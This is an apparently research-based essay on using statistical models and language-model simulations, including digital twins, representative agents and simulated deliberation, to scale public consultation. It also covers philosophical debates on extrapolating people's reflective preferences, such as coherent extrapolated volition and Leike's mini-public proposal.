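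In their 2022 tests, Konya and colleagues designed two schemes for collecting votes and reported that data efficiency grew in proportion to the number of votes. An earlier abstract included the claim that efficiency "grows boundlessly". A consultation could therefore add people and statements without requiring more votes from each person. For example, if the city doubles both its participants and its statements, and everyone still casts 20 votes, each statement still receives 40. There is then as much evidence for each position as before, while data efficiency rises from 25 to 50. This reasoning fails if a larger consultation brings in new kinds of disagreement, because each additional dimension takes more votes to estimate.

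### Similar words, opposite views

Using text to place statements risks putting opposing views close together. "The council should close the centre to cars" and "The council should not close the centre to cars" have the same topic and almost the same words, yet supporters of one will oppose the other. Subtler differences in meaning can also change how people vote. Small and colleagues report that, in the Uber discussion, the company's opponents tended to reject the statement that taxi drivers "have bad manners" but did not dispute that the taxi service could improve.

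*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) shows that ordinary embeddings often fail here. One participant wrote that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. A standard embedding model gave this text a similarity of 0.87 to a copy with the position reversed, but only 0.82 to a paraphrase.

This failure is easy to miss in real data, because people who agree also tend to use similar words. In real consultations, participants' approval rate was 15 to 20 percentage points higher for the fifth of statements most similar to their own text than for the least similar fifth. Blair and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting similarity into a part that reflects opinion and a part that reflects wording, style and topic. In the example above, the agreeing text's similarity score is 0.05 lower than the reversed text's, so the model ranks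 the wrong text first. Only this total difference is known, but it could arise if opinion favoured the agreeing text by 0.10 and wording favoured the reversed one by 0.15.

To separate the two parts, they had a language model rewrite each of 875 texts by real participants twice, once keeping the opinion and changing the words, and once keeping the words and reversing the opinion. Four widely used embedding models ranked the agreeing version first 48%, 27%, 8% and 6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

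To fix this, they trained the models on synthetic examples of the same kind, in which similar wording always points to the wrong answer. They stopped the training early because the models would otherwise have learned to treat similar wording as a sign of disagreement. They also tried leaving the original embedding unchanged and using votes on a topic to learn which 20 of its dimensions matter for that topic. The table gives the results for the best standard model. The middle column is for predicting which of two statements a participant had rated higher, given only a text that the participant had written.

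| Embedding | Real ratings and votes | Reversed-opinion test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| Trained on synthetic examples | 68.6% | 80.0% |
| Adjusted with votes on the topic | 77.6% | 81.1% |

The jump from 48% to 80% is partly due to using the same language model instructions to produce both the training examples and the test. The improvement on real data is only 3.4 points, with accuracy rising by 12 points in a consultation on Brexit and falling by 7 in one on universal basic income. Votes on the topic itself improved predictions much more, and about 50 comparisons were enough to outperform the model trained on synthetic examples. A city could reasonably rely on text when a consultation opens and shift towards votes as they come in. Blair and colleagues advise against basing binding decisions on such embeddings.

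### Choosing the next question

Each person votes on only a few statements, so the choice of statements matters. Polis chooses them at random, using a formula that favours statements that are new, that separate the opinion groups or that many people support, and penalises statements that many people pass on. Gelauff calculates that a new statement is about ten times as likely to come up as an evenly divided one with twenty votes. After ten votes each, a statement that everyone supports is 121 times as likely to come up as one that everyone opposes, if both separate the groups equally well. Polis therefore collects little evidence about unpopular statements, including those whose first few voters happened to dislike them. A bug disabled the formula between March 2025 and July 2026, so consultations from that period showed statements with equal probability.

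It isn't obvious what such a formula should optimize. In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, Grossi (2026) lists choosing what to ask next among the problems that still lack a precise mathematical definition, and notes that researchers have hardly studied which algorithms these platforms should use.

If the aim is to predict other answers, however, the best question by the standard measure from information theory is the one expected to reduce uncertainty about those answers the most. Suppose the city wants to predict a resident's vote on the car ban, which 90% of one half of the population supports and 10% of the other half. Before she answers anything, she is equally likely to vote for or against it, which is an uncertainty of 1 bit. Asking about cycle lanes, which split the two halves in the same way, makes one outcome 82% likely and cuts the uncertainty to 0.68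 bits. Asking about library hours, which 60% of one half and 40% of the other want to extend, makes one outcome only 58% likely and leaves 0.98 bits. The cycle-lane question therefore removes about 17 times as much uncertainty as the library question.

*Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (Wang, Zollo and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to questions in ordinary language by training a language model to predict people's answers. For each possible next question, the model simulates the person's reply and estimates how uncertain their later answers would still be. On the game of twenty questions, opinion polls and student assessments, the method consistently predicted better than the alternatives tested.

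A survey can save more by also choosing whom to ask. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Whom to Query for What*, combine a language model that chooses the question with a network that links people to their demographic traits and to the answers they have given. Each round goes as follows:

1. The language model estimates how much each candidate question would reduce uncertainty, adding up the expected reductions for everyone in the group.
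2. The network gives each person a position based on their traits and answers. The method sorts people into clusters and questions the person at the centre of each.
3. The network uses their replies to predict how everyone else would have answered. As in a latent-factor model, it multiplies the position of a person by the position of an answer.
4. The language model treats these predictions as part of each person's record when it chooses the next question.

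Ding and colleagues judged the method by how well it predicted the whole group's answers to questions that nobody had been asked. It beat the alternatives on three sets of opinion data. On the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, the relative gain was more than 12% when the method could question only a tenth of the group. (If another method got 50% of answers right, a 12% relative gain would mean 56%.)

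These gains apply to a fairly favourable situation, because the network must first learn from an earlier group that answered the same questions. That suits a survey that runs every year better than a consultation where residents write their own statements. Predicted answers also influence which questions come next, so early errors can affect later rounds. The method selects people at the centres of clusters to question, so it may rarely include anyone with an unusual combination of views.

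### Newcomers, new issues and unusual combinations

A latent-factor model has no position for a resident who has not voted yet, so it can only predict that she will vote like the average participant. The network of Ding and colleagues uses her age, education and other traits instead. Like poststratification, this works only to the extent that people with the same traits think alike. Blair and colleagues can estimate her position from a single written opinion, but without votes on the topic, their predictions are right only about two-thirds of the time.

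Votes on a new issue are harder to predict than the votes of a new participant. If a council proposes surveillance cameras, residents' positions on traffic and parking may not help predict how they would vote. The usual test, which hides random votes, won't reveal this problem because the model still has other people's votes on the same statements. A fairer test would hide every vote on a topic.

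Some people's views do not follow the usual divisions. A resident might take the pro-car side on everything except the ban, which she supports because her daughter has asthma. Each further vote she casts on roads or parking raises the model's estimate of the probability that she opposes the ban. If 50 of the 1,000 participants are like her, only about two of them will have voted on the ban. Ignoring them barely lowers a model's overall accuracy, so high accuracy does not show that the model represents them correctly. Lequeu and colleagues designed their benchmark to expose this problem. The city could reduce the risk by using a few of each person's votes on randomly chosen statements, including ones whose answers the model already predicts with high confidence.

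## Using language models to answer in people's place

A language model might be able to predict votes on surveillance cameras before anyone has voted on them, which a latent-factor model cannot do. Language models are trained on decades of written arguments about cameras, crime and privacy. Someone who thinks the police have too much power will probably dislike cameras, and a model trained on enough arguments can learn that connection. Proponents hope to use such connections, along with a person's or group's known views, to predict their answers to questions that nobody in a consultation has answered. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) points out that novels, obituaries and online threads about career regret contain more information about what people value than any single survey could collect.

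Researchers have tried four main designs, which start from very different information.

| Design | What the model receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic prompt | Traits such as age, education and party | A typical answer for someone with those traits |
| Digital twin | One person's earlier answers or interview | That person's predicted answers |
| Model fitted to survey data | Many people's real answers, used to adjust the model or to weight its simulated people | Predicted answers for individuals or totals for a population |
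| Agent | An interview with the person about the issue | Arguments on the person's behalf in a discussion |

### From known opinions to new ones

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolating to Unknown Opinions Using LLMs*, define opinion extrapolation as predicting a group's opinions on new topics from its opinions on known ones. They take everyone in a set of polls who gave a certain answer, for example that science has mostly been good for society, and count how those people answered another question, such as how worried they are about climate change. They then put the first answer into a language model's prompt, ask the second question, and compare the model's probabilities for each option with the people's answers:

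similarity = 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of options. W, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average number of steps along the scale that answers must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose 60% of the group are very worried, 30% fairly worried and 10% not worried, while the model's probabilities are 30%, 40% and 30%. Then W is 0.5, and the similarity is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75.

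Zhang and colleagues tested a small version of Llama 2, a 2023 model, on each of five political topics, starting once from support and once from opposition. Averaged over these ten conditions, similarity on the new topics was 0.36 for a baseline without the known opinion and 0.41 with that opinion in the prompt. It rose to 0.53 when they fine-tuned the model (continued its training) to express the known opinion, without training it on the new topics. This is decent evidence that the model's original training had already linked the topics. The predictions were still poor, since spreading the probability evenly over the options scores at least 0.5 on any question under this formula.

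A city that needs only totals does not have to predict individuals. *Prompts to Proxies* (Wang, Khoo and Wang, 2026) has a language model play many invented characters with different ideologies, dispositions and values, and steers the search towards characters whose answers vary. A regression then selects a few characters and weights them so that their combined answers match real survey results. Suppose 60% of residents want cheaper parking and 40% want the car ban. A driver who wants only the parking and a cyclist who wants only the ban reproduce these totals with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If the driver supports cameras and the cyclist opposes them, predicted support for cameras is 60%.

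On unseen questions from 14 rounds of the American Trends Panel, a national survey, the method's mean squared error averaged 0.014, a 43% improvement on methods that use prompts alone, at a cost of about $0.80 per survey. Its predicted shares were typically off by about 12 percentage points, so it could easily get the majority wrong on a close question. More than one set of characters can also match the same survey, and two sets that give the same results on parking and the ban may give different results on cameras.

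Abdel Haq and colleagues prepared 28 life stories, randomly varied details such as income and age at death, and asked about 3,000 Americans which of two lives they would prefer for themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs before the survey results were public, so it could not have learned the results in training. The baseline was agreement between two people who saw the same pair, which was 61%, a correlation of 0.22. GPT-5.4's choices correlated with people's at 0.33, or 0.36 when it reasoned before choosing, which corresponds to agreement of 66% to 68%.

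It may seem odd that a language model predicts a person's choice better than another person's choice does. People are inconsistent, however. When they saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74% of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people answer as if at random in about 30% of cases, and that in an average pair 80% of people truly prefer one of the stories. Always naming the majority's favourite would then give a correlation with a random person's answer of about

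0.7 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.42

Another person does worse because they also answer at random some of the time and are sometimes in the minority. GPT-5.4 picked the majority's favourite in an estimated 86% to 92% of pairs.

GPT-5.4 also came fairly close to the trade-offs people made. When it chose without reasoning, the amounts of income it implicitly traded for a longer life or easier work were within 50% of the human estimates. When it reasoned before choosing, it predicted individual choices better but matched these trade-offs less accurately. One warning sign is that, without reasoning, the order of the stories influenced its choices about five times as strongly as it influenced people's, and in the opposite direction.

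The study supports using a model to estimate what a typical American prefers, but offers little support for predicting a particular person's preferences, because giving the model the respondent's age, gender, family situation and answers to eight attitude questions did not meaningfully improve the results.

### Digital twins of survey respondents

Interest in simulated respondents grew after Argyle and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models given demographic prompts could reproduce overall patterns in American political surveys. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) describes this result as the field's optimistic starting point. In 2024, *Synthetic replacements for human survey data* tested ChatGPT 3.5 by giving it the traits of real participants in a large election survey and asking it to rate social and political groups. The simulated answers misrepresented how opinion varied across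 the population and within subgroups. These studies used old models, but demographic prompts still work badly with new ones.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence. The researchers have since rerun the study with Claude Opus 5.5, a model from 2026. An AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours, and the participants also completed surveys. After removing the answers they wanted to predict, the researchers used this material to predict how each participant answered 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Participants answered the same questions again two weeks later.

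| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic traits | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a smaller model fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic traits added only about one percentage point to giving everyone the most common answer. The interview and survey answers together added 13.5 points.

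Developers often divide a twin's accuracy by people's own consistency, which here gives 72.8/79.5, or 92%. Giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75% on this measure, so it is more informative to measure how much of the gap between the accuracy of the most common answer and people's own consistency the twins closed. They closed 13.5 of 20.2 points, or two-thirds. In economic games with real money, the twins predicted choices no better than demographic prompts did, and neither beat predicting the average choice.

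Twins performed much worse in a broader test. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then tested them against the same people's responses in 19 new studies. These covered 164 measures, such as willingness to share a news article and attitudes towards hiring algorithms. Accuracy, defined as 100% minus the average error as a share of the scale, was 74.8% for the twins, 74.6% for demographic prompts and 62.9% for random answers. The extra answers therefore barely improved accuracy.

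The twins did help somewhat in telling people apart. The average correlation between their answers and people's answers was 0.20, against 0.15 for demographic prompts. Correlation can rise without accuracy rising because correlation depends on the order of people's answers. If two people rate something 2 and 4, predictions of 3 and 5 put them in the right order, but both are off by a point. Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and changed several settings, but the highest correlation they reached was 0.23.

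On questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.64 between twins' answers and people's own, compared with 0.76 between people's own answers two weeks apart. A two-hour conversation about someone's life provides plenty of clues about the familiar subjects the General Social Survey covers, such as religion, family and trust in institutions, but Peng and colleagues often asked about unfamiliar situations. Twins can therefore be useful for some questions and nearly useless for others.

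Correlations from different studies may also measure different things. If everyone wants clean water and nobody wants higher taxes, twins that all give those two answers will match the pattern across questions perfectly without distinguishing one person from another. Peng and colleagues instead calculated the correlation across people, one question at a time, which shows whether twins can identify who is more likely to support something. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 participants in a German household survey and reported accuracy of up to 78.8% and a correlation of up to 0.59. These are the best results from 60 ways of building the twins, so an organiser who picks one in advance should expect lower figures.

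### Lost variety and uneven errors

Twins resemble one another too closely. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 measures that Peng and colleagues used. In Park and colleagues' study, the standard deviation of simulated answers was 70% of people's with demographic prompts and 87% with interviews and surveys. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a Dutch survey, including people's earlier answers made the overall distribution more realistic. But predictions for individuals remained limited, and the simulated people did not reproduce how real respondents' answers related to one another.

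Simulated people also have views that are too consistent. In the study by Park and colleagues, the average correlation between two attitudes was 0.12 among real participants, 0.36 among people simulated from demographic prompts, and 0.21 among people simulated from interviews and surveys. So residents with unusual combinations of views, like the pro-car resident who supports the ban, are probably rarer in a simulated city than in the real one.

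Peng and colleagues found their digital twins more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Richer information seems to reduce some of the gaps in accuracy between groups. In the study by Park and colleagues, the difference between the best- and worst-predicted education groups fell from 6.9 percentage points with demographic prompts to 2.7 with interviews and surveys. For political ideology, it fell from 7.9 to 5.2 points. The ideology groups' own consistency over two weeks also differed by 5.2 points, so the remaining gap may have more to do with how steadily people answer than with the model. The gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

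Some errors shift everyone's predicted answers in the same direction. In tests by Peng and colleagues, twins gave answers that were more accepting of hiring algorithms than those of the people they represented, and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. An AI company that consulted twins about its own products could get more favorable answers than people would give.

The greatest practical problem may be that simulations do best on questions for which people already have data. Morris, Leff and Enns report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that their simulation came within about two points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval rating, but was up to 12.8 points off on newer or less prominent questions. Their employer, Verasight, sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result, but Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their digital twins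 showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stick with a preselected option, in a classic experiment described in textbooks and articles, but not in a new one. Memorisation can't explain every accurate prediction, since GPT-5.4 predicted majority choices between life stories whose results were still unpublished. Still, a city consultation consists mostly of new, local questions, so organisers should check predictions against at least a few real answers.

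### Agents that argue for a person

Some researchers want language models to take part in discussions on people's behalf, as well as predict their answers. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent interviewed a person about an issue and then represented that person in a written discussion with other agents. After each round, another AI system drafted a policy and revised it in response to the arguments.

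They first tried this with simulated people and open-ended policies, but the agents agreed so readily that each discussion ended as early as it could. To make agreement harder, the researchers had the agents divide a budget among four priorities, so that more money for one meant less for another. On AI and privacy, for example, the priorities included requiring consent for the use of personal data and restricting government surveillance.

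To measure an agent's influence, Anthis and colleagues compared the group's final budget with the one the represented person wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets)

If a person wants to divide the money 40/30/20/10 and the group settles on 25/25/25/25, the differences add up to 40 points and the similarity is 80. In 6,000 discussions between agents built on Google's Gemini models, the average similarity was 75.0. Even unrelated budgets overlap a good deal, so budgets from groups in which the person had no agent still scored 68.8. Having an agent in the group raised the similarity by 6.2 points.

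Instructions changed this influence considerably. Each additional ten words per message brought the budget 0.36 points closer to the person's wishes, so going from 5 to 100 words brought it about 3.4 points closer, more than half the effect of having an agent at all. Using the least cooperative setting instead of the most cooperative added about 3.1 points, and stating preferences as numbers added 2.5. Agents that spoke last in each round did 1.75 points better than those that spoke first, while instructions to argue more analytically made no detectable difference. In a separate experiment with models from five companies, agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least. All these results come from simulated people, but they suggest that residents who know how to instruct an agent, or can afford a better one, could gain an advantage unrelated to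 how many people share their views.

Anthis and colleagues then ran an experiment with 746 real participants, each of whom tried three processes in random order. In one, they took part directly in a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and took their place in the discussion. In the third, the baseline, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. When participants compared the three at the end, they rated taking part directly 7.6 out of ten on average, the agent 6.9 and the single AI system 6.1. Most participants preferred to take part themselves.

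The researchers also report that agents recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction and 82% of the gap in fairness. The gap is the difference between the single AI system and taking part directly, so 0% would mean that agents were no better than the single system and 100% that they were as good as direct participation. In the satisfaction questionnaire after each process, agents scored 0.26 standard deviations above the single system and direct participation 0.38 above it:

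0.26 / 0.38 = 68%

The percentage depends on which questionnaire is used. Repeating the calculation gives 58% with the ratings participants gave at the end and 40% with those they gave during the processes. The remaining difference in fairness between agents and direct participation was small enough to be due to chance.

These figures cannot show how agents compare with a citizens' assembly, because even the people who took part directly talked only to machines. Participants split evenly when asked to compare agents with a discussion among humans. They had little to lose from a bad budget, and people who already used AI or liked it were more satisfied with every process. Even so, about 80% were moderately or extremely worried that people might manipulate such a system. One participant wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled".

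### Consent and authority

Many critics would argue that even if a digital twin could predict a resident's vote perfectly, the council could not count the prediction as her vote. By voting, she tells the council what she wants and also exercises her share of authority over the decision. A prediction can only provide the information. Similarly, a bank that correctly predicts that she would accept a loan can't sign the contract for her.

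Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue that parts of the democratic process are valuable in themselves, so automating them loses something even when the decision stays the same. They add that people with unequal power and deep disagreements need fair, transparent procedures for settling conflicts. They would keep language models out of formal decisions but use them to strengthen public debate outside those decisions. Pew Research Center takes a similar view of polling. It has studied AI simulations but does not report their results as public opinion. It argues that the point of a poll is to ask real people, even if simulations become more accurate.

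The experiment by Anthis and colleagues offers some support for this objection. Participants generally agreed that their agents represented them accurately, and differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of the gap in satisfaction between using an agent and taking part directly. People may therefore want something from participation that accurate representation doesn't provide. The study did not identify what this is, but it may be the chance to reconsider. Participants changed their own preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion, compared with 13.9 when an agent took their place.

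Anthis and colleagues reply that agents should amplify human input rather than replace it. Nobody has time to take part in every decision that affects them, and companies and governments now make many of these decisions without asking the public. Agents could contribute to technical discussions that people would need months of training to join, or to discussions of confidential information that an organisation can't share with thousands of people. In such cases, people usually wouldn't participate at all without an agent, so their preference for speaking for themselves is not a strong reason to reject agents.

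This reply works best when a resident chooses to have an agent, tells it what she wants, can read what it argued and can overrule it. People already delegate like this to lawyers and elected representatives. The reply is much weaker for a twin that a company builds from someone's old survey answers, because that person has delegated nothing and may not know the twin exists. Agents may also gradually replace residents if organisers find them cheaper than inviting people. The Conversation's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* warns that synthetic respondents could weaken the connection between decision makers and the people their decisions affect. Organisers can guard against this by asking residents to vote on the agents' draft policy, as the trials on Remesh did with their guidelines.

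## Extrapolating to what people would want after reflection

Even a resident who votes in person can vote for the wrong thing by her own standards. Suppose she opposes the car ban because she thinks it would end the bus that takes her mother to hospital. The plan would double that service, but she voted on 20 statements in her lunch break and never read the plan. A method that predicts votes accurately will reproduce her mistake by predicting that she votes against the ban.

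Some philosophers and AI researchers would rather extrapolate to a person's reflective preference, the one she would hold if she knew the facts and had time to think. People usually vote as they do for a reason, and when the reason turns out to be false, they want to change their vote. A council that holds her to her original vote follows what she said rather than what she was trying to achieve. The same argument applies to moral opinions. If someone in 1800 had built a machine to carry out the prevailing opinions of the time forever, it might have preserved slavery, and people today may hold views that their descendants will find just as shocking.

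### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed the most ambitious version of this target, as the goal for an AI far more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was.

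A single fact separates Fred's decision from his volition. Harder questions call for larger changes to the person, and Yudkowsky describes four:

- **Knowing more.** Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
- **Thinking faster, which includes thinking better.** Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler way after another week of thought.
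- **Being more the person one wishes to be.** Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by the decision if his hatred faded. His volition does not include the murder.
- **Having grown up further together.** People form their views in company, so the extrapolation should include their influence on one another.

People's own wishes also govern the procedure, which should count only the desires that a person would want it to count.

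Yudkowsky uses three terms for what can go wrong. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the actual person. Fred would accept box B as soon as someone told him about the diamond, so the distance is short. Giving up the murder is at medium distance. At long distance, the person can't understand the result at all, as when unimaginably advanced future selves attach a huge value to cheesecake. *Spread* is unpredictability. If someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on unforeseeable events, there is no single answer to extrapolate to. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse the banana if she got it and complain if she didn't.

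All three are reasons for caution, but they count more heavily against using extrapolated preferences to promote something than against using them to prevent something. If people's future selves would love cheesecake, that isn't a good reason to fill their lives with cheesecake today, but it is probably a reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

The word "coherent" refers to agreement among people. A superintelligent AI would affect everyone, and Yudkowsky did not want its programmers to choose whose wishes should win. In his proposal, the AI would therefore act only where many people's extrapolated volitions clearly agree and few strongly disagree. This differs from majority rule, because a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. If strengths could be added up, the 10% would have to care more than six times as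 much to win, but Yudkowsky gives no scale for comparing strengths.

Yudkowsky argues against the alternative of giving each person what she individually would want. A collective process, he argues, could later hand control to individuals, but a system that began with individual control could never revise the rules for how individuals affect one another. He also gives the example of six-month-old infants, who have no wish to grow into adults.

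Yudkowsky expects reflection to bring people closer to agreement, since many disagreements rest on different guesses about facts or on poor reasoning. He adds that hostile wishes tend to cancel out, because two groups that hate each other want opposite things, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. This is more a hope than an argument, and he accepts that humanity may turn out to want nothing in common, in which case the system should shut down safely. A majority could also agree on something bad. If 80% of extrapolated humanity were selfish, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. Yudkowsky suggests a "Last Judge" as a possible safeguard, a person who would inspect the outcome and could stop it but not edit it.

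Much of the proposal remains unspecified. Yudkowsky calls distance, spread and muddle ad hoc and gives no units for them. He does not settle how far to extrapolate or how to model a mind well enough to do it. While finishing the essay, he changed his mind about the rules for weighing agreement and decided they might not belong in the system's starting design. These gaps matter because, as he accepts, different starting definitions may lead to different final answers, each best by its own standard. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he wrote that the proposed goal is far too complicated for anyone to teach an AI on the first attempt.

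### Why listen to an idealised self?

Philosophers have long debated a version of this idea for one person. According to ideal-adviser theories, what is good for someone is what a fully informed and rational version of her would want for her. Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated, and milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. The informed Lonnie need not be thirsty himself, because the question is what he would want if he were in the actual Lonnie's position.

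David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that anyone could be fully informed in the way these theories require. An adviser comparing two lives must know what each is like to live, which a written description may not convey. But living one life changes how the next one feels. Someone who has spent years in a big city can no longer experience an Amish life the way someone who has known nothing else does. The adviser's verdict may therefore depend on which life came first, and more information won't show which verdict is right, since both orders include the same lives. Sobel considers an adviser who forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, but he sees little reason to trust such an adviser's judgment.

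Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) adds the problem that acquiring all that information could change a person's character so much that she no longer shares her earlier self's concerns. A religious resident, for example, might be told that her fully informed self has lost her faith and wants her to stop going to church. She could accept that this self knows more than she does and still ask why its wishes should decide what is good for her.

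Defenders of extrapolation can reply to Sobel that some questions don't require living every possible life, such as the resident's question of whether the bus will still run. For larger questions, they can discard any verdict that depends on the order in which someone has the experiences. In Yudkowsky's terms, such a verdict has a large spread, which is a reason to leave the decision open. This answer is sound, but it leaves people without advice on some of the choices where they most want it, such as whether to have children or change religion.

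In *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996), Rosati suggested that an idealisation has authority only if the actual person, thinking calmly under ordinary conditions, would care what she would want under it. The resident would presumably care what she would think after reading the bus timetable, but perhaps not after losing her faith. Yudkowsky's rule that people's own wishes govern the procedure serves a similar purpose.

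Both rules bring back some of the original ignorance, because a person who considers doubt sinful will reject the reflection that might change her mind. Yudkowsky points out that many Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, including its interracial marriages. If actual people can veto whatever horrifies them, extrapolation cannot correct their prejudices, but without a veto, whoever runs the procedure can overrule them and claim to be doing what they really want. Yudkowsky would treat humans and machines differently. He thinks a human helper should stop when a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering in others' lives in the name of helping them. A city council consists of humans, so by this standard it can correct a mistake about buses but should not go much further.

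### Leike's proposal

Leike (2023), in *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values*, replaces the imagined adviser with a discussion that people can actually hold. Leike, who then worked on AI alignment at OpenAI, starts from mini-publics, small groups of randomly selected people who study an issue, debate it and reach a decision. Running a reasonably representative one costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a chatbot faces millions of questions that involve values. Leike would therefore train a language model to imitate such groups:

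1. Researchers collect questions on which informed people disagree because they care about different things, such as how a chatbot should respond when someone asks about abortion.
2. They hire people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on these questions and record everything. Each participant writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions that shape their views. AI assistants gather facts and explain them, so that the participants can concentrate on the value judgments.
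3. They train a language model on the recordings to reproduce what each participant said and decided, given that person's background.
4. For a new question, copies of the model with different backgrounds deliberate, and a voting rule or a negotiated compromise turns their views into one answer.

Leike imagines a button beside each ChatGPT response that lets a user dispute it. Pressing the button would start a simulated mini-public, and the user could read the debate or join in. If the simulated group disagreed with the chatbot, the case could go to human reviewers. Leike estimates that a dollar could buy a simulated deliberation that would take people dozens of hours. He wants real people to keep making the important decisions and sees the simulation as a cheap approximation of human deliberation for the rest.

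Nobody can observe what humanity would want if it had grown up further together, so the proposal has a model predict what 50 people would decide after a weekend of discussion, which researchers can observe. To test the model, they can keep some questions out of the training data, put them to a new group of real people, and compare the group's verdicts with the model's. Leike considers this the most relevant measure of success, and also the most expensive. A cheaper one is to ask the original participants how well the model represents them. The usual training score, which depends on predicting exact words, is a poor measure of whether the model has captured anyone's values.

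A fair comparison also needs more than one real group per question. Suppose 55% of the public would support a rule after deliberating. If the members of a random panel of 51 made up their minds independently, about 76% of such panels would have a majority in favour. Two panels would then reach the same verdict only

0.76² + 0.24² = 64%

of the time. A perfect simulation of the public could therefore disagree with a real panel on many close questions. Comparing percentages reveals more than comparing verdicts.

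A model that passed this test would match only what people decide under one set of conditions. Passing would not show that those decisions are wiser than people's earlier opinions, or closer to what they would want with unlimited knowledge. Leike describes the proposal as a step towards Yudkowsky's goal, but wants it to represent the values people have now. A full version would have to simulate people changing their minds over time, which he thought the models of 2023 could not do well. He also thinks it would be difficult, in the longer term, to make simulated people cleverer without changing their values, because education tends to change the values of real people.

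*Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, objects that the method could tie the whole future to the opinions of a dozen ordinary people from 2025, and that companies might pick participants to get the answers they want. Leike answers the first objection by proposing to record new deliberations as people's views change, which makes moral progress as slow as it is now. He concedes much of the second, since the few people recorded have far more influence than anyone else.

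### How much real deliberation changes opinions

The case for this target would be weak if good discussion didn't change people's opinions. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to find out whether it does. Organisers survey a random sample and invite its members to an event. Participants read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issue in moderated small groups, question experts and answer the survey again. In the best studies, a control group answers the same surveys without attending, so researchers can separate the event's effects from those of the news.

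Deliberation can change people's views a lot. In 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing five national issues. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying for legal residence fell from about 80% to about 40%.

Other opinions hardly change after discussion. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues describe an experiment in and around New Haven, Connecticut. Half the participants discussed a proposed airport expansion and then the sharing of tax revenue between towns, while the other half discussed them in reverse order. A survey between the two discussions separated their effects. Views changed only slightly on the airport, which was already a familiar controversy, but much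 more on revenue sharing, which few people had thought about. If a city's residents have argued about its car ban for years, the city would therefore expect their first answers about the ban to be a better guide to their considered views than their first answers on obscure questions.

The split among people with an opinion can also stay stable while many others make up their minds. In 2017 a panel of South Koreans considered whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Among panel members who had chosen a side, 57.0% favoured construction at the start, 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after a three-day session. But over a third of the panel was undecided at first and only about 3% at the end, so support among the whole panel rose from 37% to 57%. Overall, the members who had been undecided split much as the others already had.

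The evidence gives only modest support to Yudkowsky's hope that reflection makes people agree. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, examined 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue from 21 deliberative polls. They found at most a faint tendency for group members' views to become more alike, and no general tendency to move towards extremes or towards the views of more privileged members. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, similarly reports that among 407 people in 12 citizens' assemblies, the average distance between two participants' survey answers fell from 18.78 to 17.57, about 6%.

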